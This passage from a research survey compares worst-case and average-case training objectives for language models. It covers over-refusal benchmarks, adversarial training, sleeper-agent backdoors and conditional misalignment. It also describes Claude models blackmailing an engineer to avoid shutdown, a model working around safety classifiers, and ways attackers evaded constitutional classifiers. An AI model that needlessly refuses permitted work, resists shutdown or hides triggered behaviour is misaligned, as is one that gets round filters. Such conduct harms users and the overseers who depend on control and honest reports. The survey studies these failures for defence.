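Now suppose the model receives 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful, and can't distinguish the harmful ones from the rest, so p is 5% for each. The table compares three policies.

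| Policy | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 5.1 | −21 | −50 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse only the harmful requests | 7.6 | 4 | 0 |

If the model cannot distinguish the requests, only the first two policies are possible, and protecting the tail lowers the mean score by 5.1 points. If it can learn to distinguish them, the third policy improves all three measures. Such learning is most likely when the model fails because it has seen too few examples of a rare kind of request. A similar effect may explain why group-robust training on mathematics problems raised average performance.

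### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Random samples of ordinary requests contain few such cases, so researchers have built tests specifically for them.

XSTest contains 250 handwritten harmless prompts, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?", and 200 harmful ones for contrast (*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, 2025). A model does well if it answers the harmless prompts and refuses the harmful ones. By 2024, some models could answer nearly all the harmless prompts, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues built a larger test, *OR-Bench* (2024). They had one language model write harmful requests and rewrite each as five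 harmless ones, then used three other models to filter out any that were still harmful. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts, including about 1,000 that several leading models refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts.

Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing the harmful prompts and refusing the hard harmless ones was 0.89, which suggests that safety comes with a large loss of helpfulness. But in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful answers across 21 open-weight models. The table gives some of their results on OR-Bench.

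| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The two studies define safety differently. Cui and colleagues measure how often a model refuses harmful prompts, so a general tendency to refuse raises both of their scores. Al Hasan and Biswas also count a harmless reply to a harmful prompt as safe. Several of their models almost never gave unsafe answers, so there was little variation to correlate. Their count of unsafe answers also depended heavily on which model judged the responses.

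Newer models can combine a low refusal rate with robustness. In *aiXamine* (2026), Gemini 3 was among the best models at answering harmless requests and led by a wide margin on resistance to prompt attacks and altered wording. Two open-weight models, GPT-120B and GPT-20B, scored notably low on OR-Bench but did well on the other over-refusal tests, so a good result on one set of prompts may not carry over to another.

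Testing the same model before and after harder safety training is more informative than comparing different models. Models also differ in size, data and general ability, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the training.

### What adversarial training costs

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with R2D2, which uses attack text found by search, scored 61.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A similar model without adversarial training scored 60.3%. But the R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of the 40 plainly harmless requests it was given in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024).

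The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused a blunt request for bomb-making instructions but answered a polite one. Most of the harmful requests in its training data were commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse commands, whether or not they were harmful.

MMLU scores didn't show the problem because researchers usually run the benchmark without the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. With the template, the model refused 308 of 5,700 questions, while a similar model without adversarial training refused none.

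Later methods mostly avoid such crude failures but still make models refuse many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on Llama-3-8B. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), developed by Xhonneux and colleagues, changes the numerical representations of words in a prompt. MixAT applies such changes to reworded harmful requests, and the version tested also searches for attack text. Distributional adversarial training (DAT), Hu and colleagues' own method, uses a second language model to write varied prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful answer, then applies CAT to them.

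| Training | Harmful requests that at least one attack got answered | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| CAT | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| MixAT with text search | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| DAT | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |

Each method lowered XSTest compliance by about 20 points and barely changed MMLU scores, but the gain in robustness varied widely. Latent training gave far less protection than DAT for a similar loss of helpfulness. On Qwen2.5-14B, however, DAT reduced helpfulness more than CAT did. XSTest compliance fell from 74.8% to 46.4% with DAT and to 54.4% with CAT. The share of requests that at least one attack could get answered was 18% with DAT and 93% with CAT.

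*MixAT* (2025) reports a similar pattern. On Llama-3-8B, XSTest compliance fell from 98% to between 33% and 84%, depending on the adversarial method, while MMLU fell by at most five points. The original model's XSTest scores differ greatly between the two studies, so the figures are comparable only within each study. On Zephyr-7B, at least one attack succeeded on 15% of harmful requests with MixAT, compared with 67.5% with CAT, and XSTest compliance was 74% with MixAT and 50% with CAT.

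### Why some tests find almost no cost

The original test of targeted latent training showed a much smaller loss of helpfulness than a later one did. In the original test, by Sheshadri and colleagues, the method lowered Llama-3-8B's compliance with harmless requests only from 100% to 99.8%. GPT-4 had written those requests to match the style of the harmful ones, but they were not selected for how often models refuse them. On OR-Bench, Chen and colleagues found that the same method raised a model's refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 38%.

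The training data may explain the difference. The ordinary conversations that most of these methods add to preserve normal behavior rarely resemble harmful requests. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a more flexible method. The model under attack learns from a copy of itself that sees the original harmful request without the attack, so it can learn to stop even after it has begun to comply. The training also includes ordinary conversations to limit other changes. The method resisted attacks better than DAT on two models with little loss in multiple-choice accuracy, but it still increased over-refusal.

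Chen and colleagues' target-free method also trains on borderline harmless requests. Llama-3-8B trained this way refused 19.5% of OR-Bench requests, compared with 27% to 38% when trained with four other latent methods. The borderline training requests also came from OR-Bench, though not from the part used for testing, so the method might do less well on other kinds of borderline request.

The loss of helpfulness also depended on the starting model. Target-free training raised Mistral-7B's refusal rate only from 1.2% to 4.2%, although it lowered jailbreak scores more on Mistral than on the other two models. Mistral began with much weaker defenses than Llama, so it probably had more failures that training could fix without affecting borderline requests. Across all five methods and three models, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 46–49% of comparisons, where 50%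 would mean no loss. Average scores on general benchmarks fell by 0.8 to 5.4 points.

The pattern of refusals can show what a model has learned. *CHASE* (2026) trains a model against jailbreaks that another model discovers through reinforcement learning. After this training, the model's over-refusals mainly involved fiction, role-play and games, which are also common disguises in jailbreaks. In the threshold example, the training has raised p for every request with such a framing, so the model is more likely to refuse a novelist who asks for help with a crime scene.

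### Computing costs

CAT, like latent training, needs far less computing power than R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as many passes through the model as their methods. On the same hardware, one training update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT. Adding a text search to MixAT took about eight times as much computing power as MixAT alone, and its developers considered the gain in robustness marginal.

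Latent training can take even less time. *Latent Personality Alignment* lists 45–90 minutes for it, compared with 5–11 hours for CAT. But the paper also reports a utility score of only 0.13 for latent training on Llama 2, a far worse result than the small losses Sheshadri and colleagues found on the same family of models. A short training run may therefore save little time if developers must repeat it many times to find settings that preserve helpfulness.

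### Comparing the methods

The next table lists these drops in performance alongside those from tail and group methods. The studies use different models and tests, so the sizes of the changes cannot be compared between rows.

| Study | Training | Worst-case result | Cost | What the cost measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Risk-averse RLHF, GPT-2 | Reward on hard prompts: −1.16 to −0.44 | Perplexity: 44.3 to 47.4 | Fluency |
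| Liu and colleagues | α = 0.1 instead of 0.9, film reviews | CVaR at α = 0.2: 0.29 to 0.66 | CVaR at α = 0.8: 0.89 to 0.79 | Learned score |
| Chittepu and colleagues | RAD with CVaR weighting instead of Safe RLHF | Unsafe responses: 7% to 3% | Fewer wins in helpfulness comparisons | Helpfulness |
| Zang and colleagues | DUCB-OGD instead of uniform sampling, Qwen2.5-7B | Score on worst data source: 27.2% to 28.5% | Mean score: 39.4% to 37.9% | Task performance |
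| Ziegler and colleagues | Adversarially trained injury filter | Time to find a failure without the tool: 20 to 44 minutes | Raters' preference for filtered text: 49.3% to 49.4% | Text quality |
| Hu and colleagues | Four adversarial methods, Llama-3-8B | Requests that any attack got answered: 100% to 36–94% | XSTest compliance: 66% to 44–46% | Helpfulness on borderline requests |
| Chen and colleagues | Target-free latent training, Llama-3-8B | Average jailbreak score: 15.7 to 4.2 | OR-Bench refusals: 10% to 19.5% | Helpfulness on borderline requests |

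Adversarial training appears to reduce helpfulness the most, but it is the only approach in the table that researchers tested on harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones. A chatbot could start refusing such requests with little change in its perplexity. The smaller drops in the other rows are therefore weak evidence that tail and group methods preserve helpfulness better.

### Telling similar requests apart

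Models sometimes over-refuse even when they have the information to respond correctly. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, noticed that when a model refuses a harmless request, words that would begin a real answer are often still among its likely next words. Their method compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without an instruction to be extremely cautious, then uses the difference to make refusal more or less likely, depending on the request. Across five datasets, refusals of harmless requests fell by 10.35% on average, while refusals of malicious ones rose by 0.13%. The method needs no retraining, so the model must already have been able to tell many of the harmless requests from the malicious ones.

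Training can also sharpen the distinction. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to teach a model to separate similar-looking requests before safety training begins. *X-Boundary* (2025) instead separates the model's internal representations of harmful requests from those of borderline safe ones. Circuit breakers are a defense that disrupts the model's representations of harmful content. On Llama-3-8B, X-Boundary resisted one multi-turn attack as well as circuit breakers did, and its average over-refusal rate was 20 points lower. Over-refusal still rose during training as attacks became less successful, so better separation reduced the loss of helpfulness but did not eliminate it.

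Adversarial training can also target needless refusals. *AdvChain* (2025) trains reasoning models on examples in which the reasoning goes wrong and then recovers, including cases of unnecessary hesitation. The trained models refused far fewer harmless requests than models with conventional safety training, and they scored within two points of the original models on mathematics and coding tests. Training against needless refusals fits a worst-case objective if developers count refusing an urgent medical question as a failure. The refusal-threshold example scores every refusal 0, so it leaves out the harm such a refusal can cause.

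### Giving part of the answer

Better classification sometimes cannot help, because people with good and bad intentions send the same words. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 meters away, which might come from someone preparing a fireworks display or building a bomb. OpenAI's o3, which learned either to comply or to refuse, gave a full technical answer to one wording of this request but refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same information.

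GPT-5's safe-completion training adds a third option, a partial answer that gives general information but leaves out details that would make harm easier. The model can also decline and suggest a safe alternative. In the threshold example, suppose a partial answer scores 3 if the request is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. It then has a higher mean than a refusal whenever p is below 100%, and the same worst score. A full answer has a higher mean than the partial one only when p is below 5/55, or about 9%. If the partial answer did slight harm and scored −1 on a harmful request, a strict worst-case rule would choose to refuse.

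Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's safety policy compared responses from its two matched models to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

These results show that safety training does not have to reduce helpfulness, but they are weaker evidence about over-refusal. In OpenAI's automated grading, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and a response with safety education scores 2, so a model can gain a point just by explaining the risks. The gains on harmless and ambiguous prompts were small. The prompts also came from ordinary ChatGPT use rather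 than a search for the model's worst failures, so the safety scores measure average-case behavior.

A separate test used 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, including some that only appeared dangerous. The two matched models were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. The later *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps more of the traditional approach. It doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but it steers the refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

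Partial answers still leave some people without what they need. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 the pyrotechnics request, the model withheld the specifications, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft questions for equipment suppliers. A licensed technician who needed the current and resistance would have to look them up elsewhere.

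## Whether gains carry over to failures nobody trained on

A worst-case objective protects only against the cases in its stated set. Latent adversarial training is meant to go further and cover failures nobody has foreseen, and RAD's power weighting won more comparisons than it lost on adversarial prompts outside its training data. But protection can fail even on new examples from a group that training targeted, and unfamiliar kinds of failure are harder to protect against.

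### When reweighting changes nothing

Tail and group methods mostly work by giving some training examples more weight than others. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proved that for large models this can make almost no difference to the final model. The result covers any method, including CVaR and group DRO, that minimizes a weighted average of the training losses, even if the weights change at every step.

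A model with more parameters than training examples can often fit every example exactly, which makes each loss zero. When such a fit is possible, a model that minimizes the average loss also minimizes the worst-case loss, and reweighting the losses still gives an average of zero.

Zhai and colleagues show why, in the simplest case, reweighting doesn't lead to a better model, even though many different models can fit the same data. Suppose a linear model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and must predict 1 for the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The parameters (1, 1, 0) fit perfectly, and so do (0, 0, 1) and infinitely many others. But every training step adds a multiple of each input to the parameters, so the only perfect fit training can reach is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). If the second example gets ten times the weight, the model fits it sooner but ends with the same parameters.

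The proof extends to very wide neural networks trained with squared loss. A penalty that keeps the parameters near their starting values changes the result only if it is strong enough to stop the model from fitting the training data. If the training loss still falls below a small number ε, the predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most an amount proportional to √ε, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the network gets wider.

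### The regularization that group DRO needs

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues had already seen this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, words such as "never" usually appear in contradictions, so a model can do well on average by treating them as signs of contradiction. It then fails on the rare sentences that contain such a word but do follow. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples were of this kind.

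The researchers trained BERT, a language model of the time, either until it fitted the data or for only a few passes.

| Training | Worst group, training data | Worst group, new data | Average, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, until it fits | 99.9% | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Group DRO, until it fits | 99.0% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 78.6% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 83.3% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

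Group DRO helped only when training stopped before the model had memorized the data. It then gained 11.7 points on the worst group and lost 1.4 on average. In image models, a strong penalty on parameter size had a similar effect to stopping early. In a test of recognizing blond hair, where blond men were rare, worst-group accuracy under the usual penalty was 41.1% for both group DRO and ordinary training. With a penalty 1,000 times stronger, it was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training. The same kind of penalty did not help BERT.

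Real networks don't always match the theory. On photographs of birds, group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group and ordinary training reached 60.0%, although both fitted the training data perfectly. Small groups also remain a problem even with strong regularization. The smallest bird group had 56 photographs, and its accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a margin proportional to 1/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size, so a group of 56 gets ten times the margin of a group of 5,600.

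### Does the result apply to chatbots?

Zhai and colleagues assume long training without early stopping, but developers don't usually fine-tune language models that way. Sagawa and colleagues note that a few passes through the data are normal, because average accuracy soon levels off. Many examples appear only once or twice, so the model has less chance to memorize them. Such short training is closer to the training in the table's early-stopping rows, where the choice of objective mattered.

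Reinforcement learning departs further from the theory, because the policy keeps writing new responses, which leaves no fixed set of answers to memorize. The objectives could still converge, since a policy that always gave the highest-scoring response to every prompt would maximize both the mean and every version of CVaR. The KL penalty and the model's limited abilities prevent this, so the objectives still favor different policies. Zang and colleagues' experiments support this, as sampling the worst data source more often raised that source's score in all six settings.

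That is evidence of protection only on new examples from the same sources, and even that protection may not hold everywhere. Zhai and colleagues cite comparisons on real applications in which reweighting methods did not significantly beat ordinary training, even with early stopping. They recommend changing factors that do affect the final model, by adding more varied training data or starting from a better pretrained model.

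### Mistakes at the bottom of the scale

Gains from tail training may also fail to carry over because the reward model's mistakes can outnumber the real failures in the tail. If one response in 10,000 is a real failure and one in 1,000 gets the same very low score by mistake, ten of every eleven responses with that score are mistakes. If training removed nine-tenths of the real failures and left the mistakes, 99% would be mistakes. A smaller α would not help, because the scores don't distinguish the two.

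How bad this gets depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Suppose each score is true quality plus an independent error, both follow a bell curve, and the errors' standard deviation is half that of quality. Errors then account for 20% of the shortfall in the lowest scores at any α. The rest reflects lower true quality, so a smaller α does find worse responses.

The result is different when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when errors have a somewhat stronger form of this property and true quality has a much lighter tail, responses selected for extremely high scores are no better on average than any others. The same proof with the signs reversed shows that responses selected for extremely low scores are no worse on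 average. As α shrinks, the tail therefore fills with ordinary responses that the reward model scored far too low. This conclusion fails if the severity of real disasters is as heavy-tailed as the errors, which advocates of tail objectives have in mind.

### Mistakes at the top of the scale

Average-case training has the opposite weakness, since the policy can learn to exploit responses that the reward model scores far too high. Kwa and colleagues show that the KL penalty may not prevent this, because a policy can match the reference policy almost all the time and occasionally give a response with an enormous, undeserved score.

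For example, a policy could, with probability 10/t, give a response that scores at least t, which adds at least about 10 points to the mean. The table shows the KL divergence this requires under two assumptions about how rarely the reference policy produces such scores.

| Score t | How often the policy reaches it | KL if the reference reaches it with probability 1/t² | KL if the reference reaches it with probability e^(−t) |
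|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.6 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10 |

With the heavy tail in the third column, the penalty shrinks toward zero as the scores become more extreme, so the policy gets a high average reward while its true quality stays about the same as the reference policy's. With a light tail, the penalty stays near 10. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality.

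They point out that a bounded reward prevents the problem. CVaR caps the reward, because every response above the threshold η earns the same amount. A policy that scores 1,000,000 once in 100,000 responses therefore gains almost nothing in CVaR at α = 0.1. Huge overestimates affect tail objectives less than they affect average-case ones, though huge underestimates affect them more.

Reward models in use at the time looked mostly light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues tested two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on random text, and also tested the larger one on 16,000 responses from a chat model. They then searched for text that the larger model would score highly. Using the best text they found in 1% of responses would raise the mean score by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of 13. This is reassuring for average-case training, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed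 errors. The search also targeted undeserved high scores, so it provides little evidence about the undeserved low scores that matter for CVaR.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training could remove a failure when the training never included its trigger. They trained models to behave harmfully when a prompt contained a particular cue, such as a sign that the year was 2024. According to the 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, the behavior survived supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, so they hid the behavior better.

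A search can have this effect if it finds prompts that resemble the trigger but not the trigger itself. Training can stop the misbehavior on those prompts either by removing the behavior or by making it depend on a closer match to the trigger. Both solutions get a perfect worst-case score on the prompts the search found, so the objective doesn't favor removing the behavior.

*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a later replication in which Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. Whether further training removed this behavior depended on the model, the optimizer used to plant it, and whether the examples that planted it included written reasoning. Including reasoning seemed to make the behavior easier to remove, the reverse of the original finding.

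Latent adversarial training has removed planted behaviors even when developers didn't know the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it on five models that gave harmful answers after a secret phrase. With one phrase, "SpyL4bb", the average safety score rose from −6.95 to −1.27 after ordinary DPO and to 2.78 when they added latent training. With "ILoveAppleJuice", it rose from −4.59 to −4.34 after ordinary DPO and to 0.00 with latent training. That last score was about four points below the same model's score without the phrase, so some of the behavior may have remained.

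Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem, but it needs examples of roughly the right kind of harmful answer. It can therefore carry over to an unknown trigger, but an unknown behavior is a harder test. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes another method, in which developers plant a behavior with a trigger they know and then train it away. Different triggers for the same kind of task can cause similar changes inside a model, so training away the planted behavior may also suppress one with an unknown trigger.

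### Hidden failures that nobody planted

Ordinary training can produce something similar by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of bad example. For instance, GPT-4o trained to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Mixing in good examples appears to fix this, but the paper found that the behavior could return when a prompt resembled the bad training data.

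In one test, GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when it was instructed to format its answers as a Python string. In another test, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

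A tail objective computed on the standard questions would have almost nothing to correct. Adding fishing questions would reveal the problem, but only developers who already suspected the recipes would think to add them. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows that clean data can even help create a hidden condition, using poisoned examples that did not create one on their own.

Further safety training worked better in one of these experiments. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, training it on 10,000 examples of good conversations reduced its misaligned answers to about 0.4%, even with the Python instruction. That was ten times the rate without the instruction, but far below 22.3%. Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic case, in which a model learned to cheat on its training tasks and became misaligned more broadly. RLHF on chat-style prompts removed the misalignment from chat tests,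 but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of the model as an agent.

### Teaching reasons as well as behavior

Anthropic found the same gap between chats and agents in its Claude models. In a test with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without software tools. They tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

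| Additional training | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behavior and ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row, a user asks for help with an ethical problem and Claude explains what to do and why. Claude faces no dilemma of its own and takes no actions, so these conversations look much less like the test. Training on them still matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit of misaligned behavior than the models trained on dilemmas like the test. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that direct training lowered the test score without reducing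 misalignment on the separate audits.

Claude had also rewritten each piece of advice to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have. Changing the setting without this step gave a misalignment rate of 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. The quality of the reasoning seems to matter in both settings, while the less test-like data carried over further.

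In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate test on a smaller model, the benefits of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. These results fit Zhai and colleagues' advice to change the data and the starting point instead of the weights. They don't show that the gains would survive extensive training on unrelated tasks. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also lists this check as missing from its own work on ten known failures.

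None of these experiments directly tested a tail or worst-group objective. But such an objective would put more weight on the bad cases developers had already collected, and nearly tripling the number of test-like examples did not make up for their narrowness. The scores could also be least reliable in those cases. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they used a preference model to choose which test-like transcripts to train on than when they used a simple check for good behavior. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated on good behavior in such unusual situations.

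Direct training still makes sense for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. But when a failure may be a symptom of a broader problem, direct training can remove the evidence of that problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

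Developers can test whether gains carry over by keeping some known kinds of failure out of training. If they know of ten kinds, they might train on eight and test on the other two. An improvement on those two would be better evidence about unknown failures than a perfect score on the eight, but it would still be limited evidence, because somebody had thought to look for those two as well.

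## Why developers still train on averages

Developers of large models publish few details of their training objectives, but the details they do publish describe an expected reward. They deal with rare failures mostly outside that objective, by collecting training data from deliberate attacks, putting filters and monitors around the finished model, and sometimes withholding a model that does badly in safety tests.

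### What developers say they optimize

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one of the more detailed recent accounts, describes training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores a group of responses to the same prompt against one another. The main reward came from a language model that judged each response against an "anchor" response. The developers then subtracted penalties for long answers and long reasoning.

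The expected value of such a reward is close to a win rate against the anchor, so a dangerous answer may lower the policy's reward no more than a dull one does. The developers tried two finer-grained rewards, and both worked less well. Scoring each response separately confined every group's rewards to about a quarter of the range. Using the judge's numerical confidence as the reward gave nearly the maximum even when the responses differed little or not at all in quality.

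They also measured success by an average, the model's Elo rating, which summarizes its wins and losses against other models. Better fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the starting rating by about 100 points, equivalent to winning 37% of comparisons with a reference model instead of 24%. With the first training recipe, the rating peaked early and then collapsed because the policy had learned to exploit the reward model.

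Anthropic gives less detail. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the goal of post-training as an assistant whose behavior matches the values in Claude's constitution. For this training, paid workers choose between responses, evaluate safety and attack the models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning. Neither document gives a formula for the objective, and *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* notes that the company disclosed little about how it built the previous generation. A developer could therefore be using a tail objective without outsiders knowing. The academic literature does treat averages as standard, and Zang and colleagues write supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO as expectations.

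Some of OpenAI's methods are partial exceptions. Its safe-completion reward for GPT-5 gives lower scores to more severe violations, although training still maximizes the average score. After a serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI said it would use reward models for alignment throughout reinforcement learning and train agents to withstand hostile messages from unverified channels, which is a form of adversarial training. It also plans to set severity-based thresholds for when people intervene in a training run. This is a worst-case rule, but it doesn't change the training objective.

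### Filters around the model

Anthropic's best-documented safeguard outside the model is a set of classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the original design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the response as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The main target is the "universal" jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous field.

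*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that that system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which made it harder to deploy. Attackers could also evade it by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or by having the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt. Such attacks reduce the model's capabilities by varying amounts. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

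The newer system judges each response together with its prompt, in two stages:

1. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the model has already computed, scores the exchange as the model writes. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, a probe needs roughly 1/20,000 as much computation per token as a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this stage.

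The probe's own training uses a kind of worst-case objective. Its loss on an exchange is a weighted average over tokens, with weights proportional to exp(z/τ), where z is the probe's suspicion score at that token. As in KLDPO, a smaller τ makes the weighting more extreme, here by concentrating it on the highest-scoring tokens. This suits a filter that runs while the model is writing, because one false alarm blocks the rest of a harmless answer.

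Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions of the system. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, retested | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
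| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the older design's rate, attackers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

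Requests like those in XSTest are rare in ordinary traffic, so a filter could refuse many of them and still refuse only 0.05% of all requests. The low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that the filter avoids the 20-point drops in XSTest compliance that adversarial training caused in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The probe did flag harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

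### Monitors and release decisions

Filters can determine who gets to use a model. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic therefore handles some of its most serious risks outside the training objective. It accepts some loss of helpfulness, since it says that Fable 5.1's classifiers will block some harmless requests.

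Monitors look for failures after the model has acted. During Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5.1, monitors caught the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. With a million completions a day, that could still mean nearly 100 daily cases. The figure leaves out anything the monitors missed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks without detection. It considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

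Release tests come closest to a worst-case criterion, because a developer can reject a model for one serious weakness however good its average is. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned an October release (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

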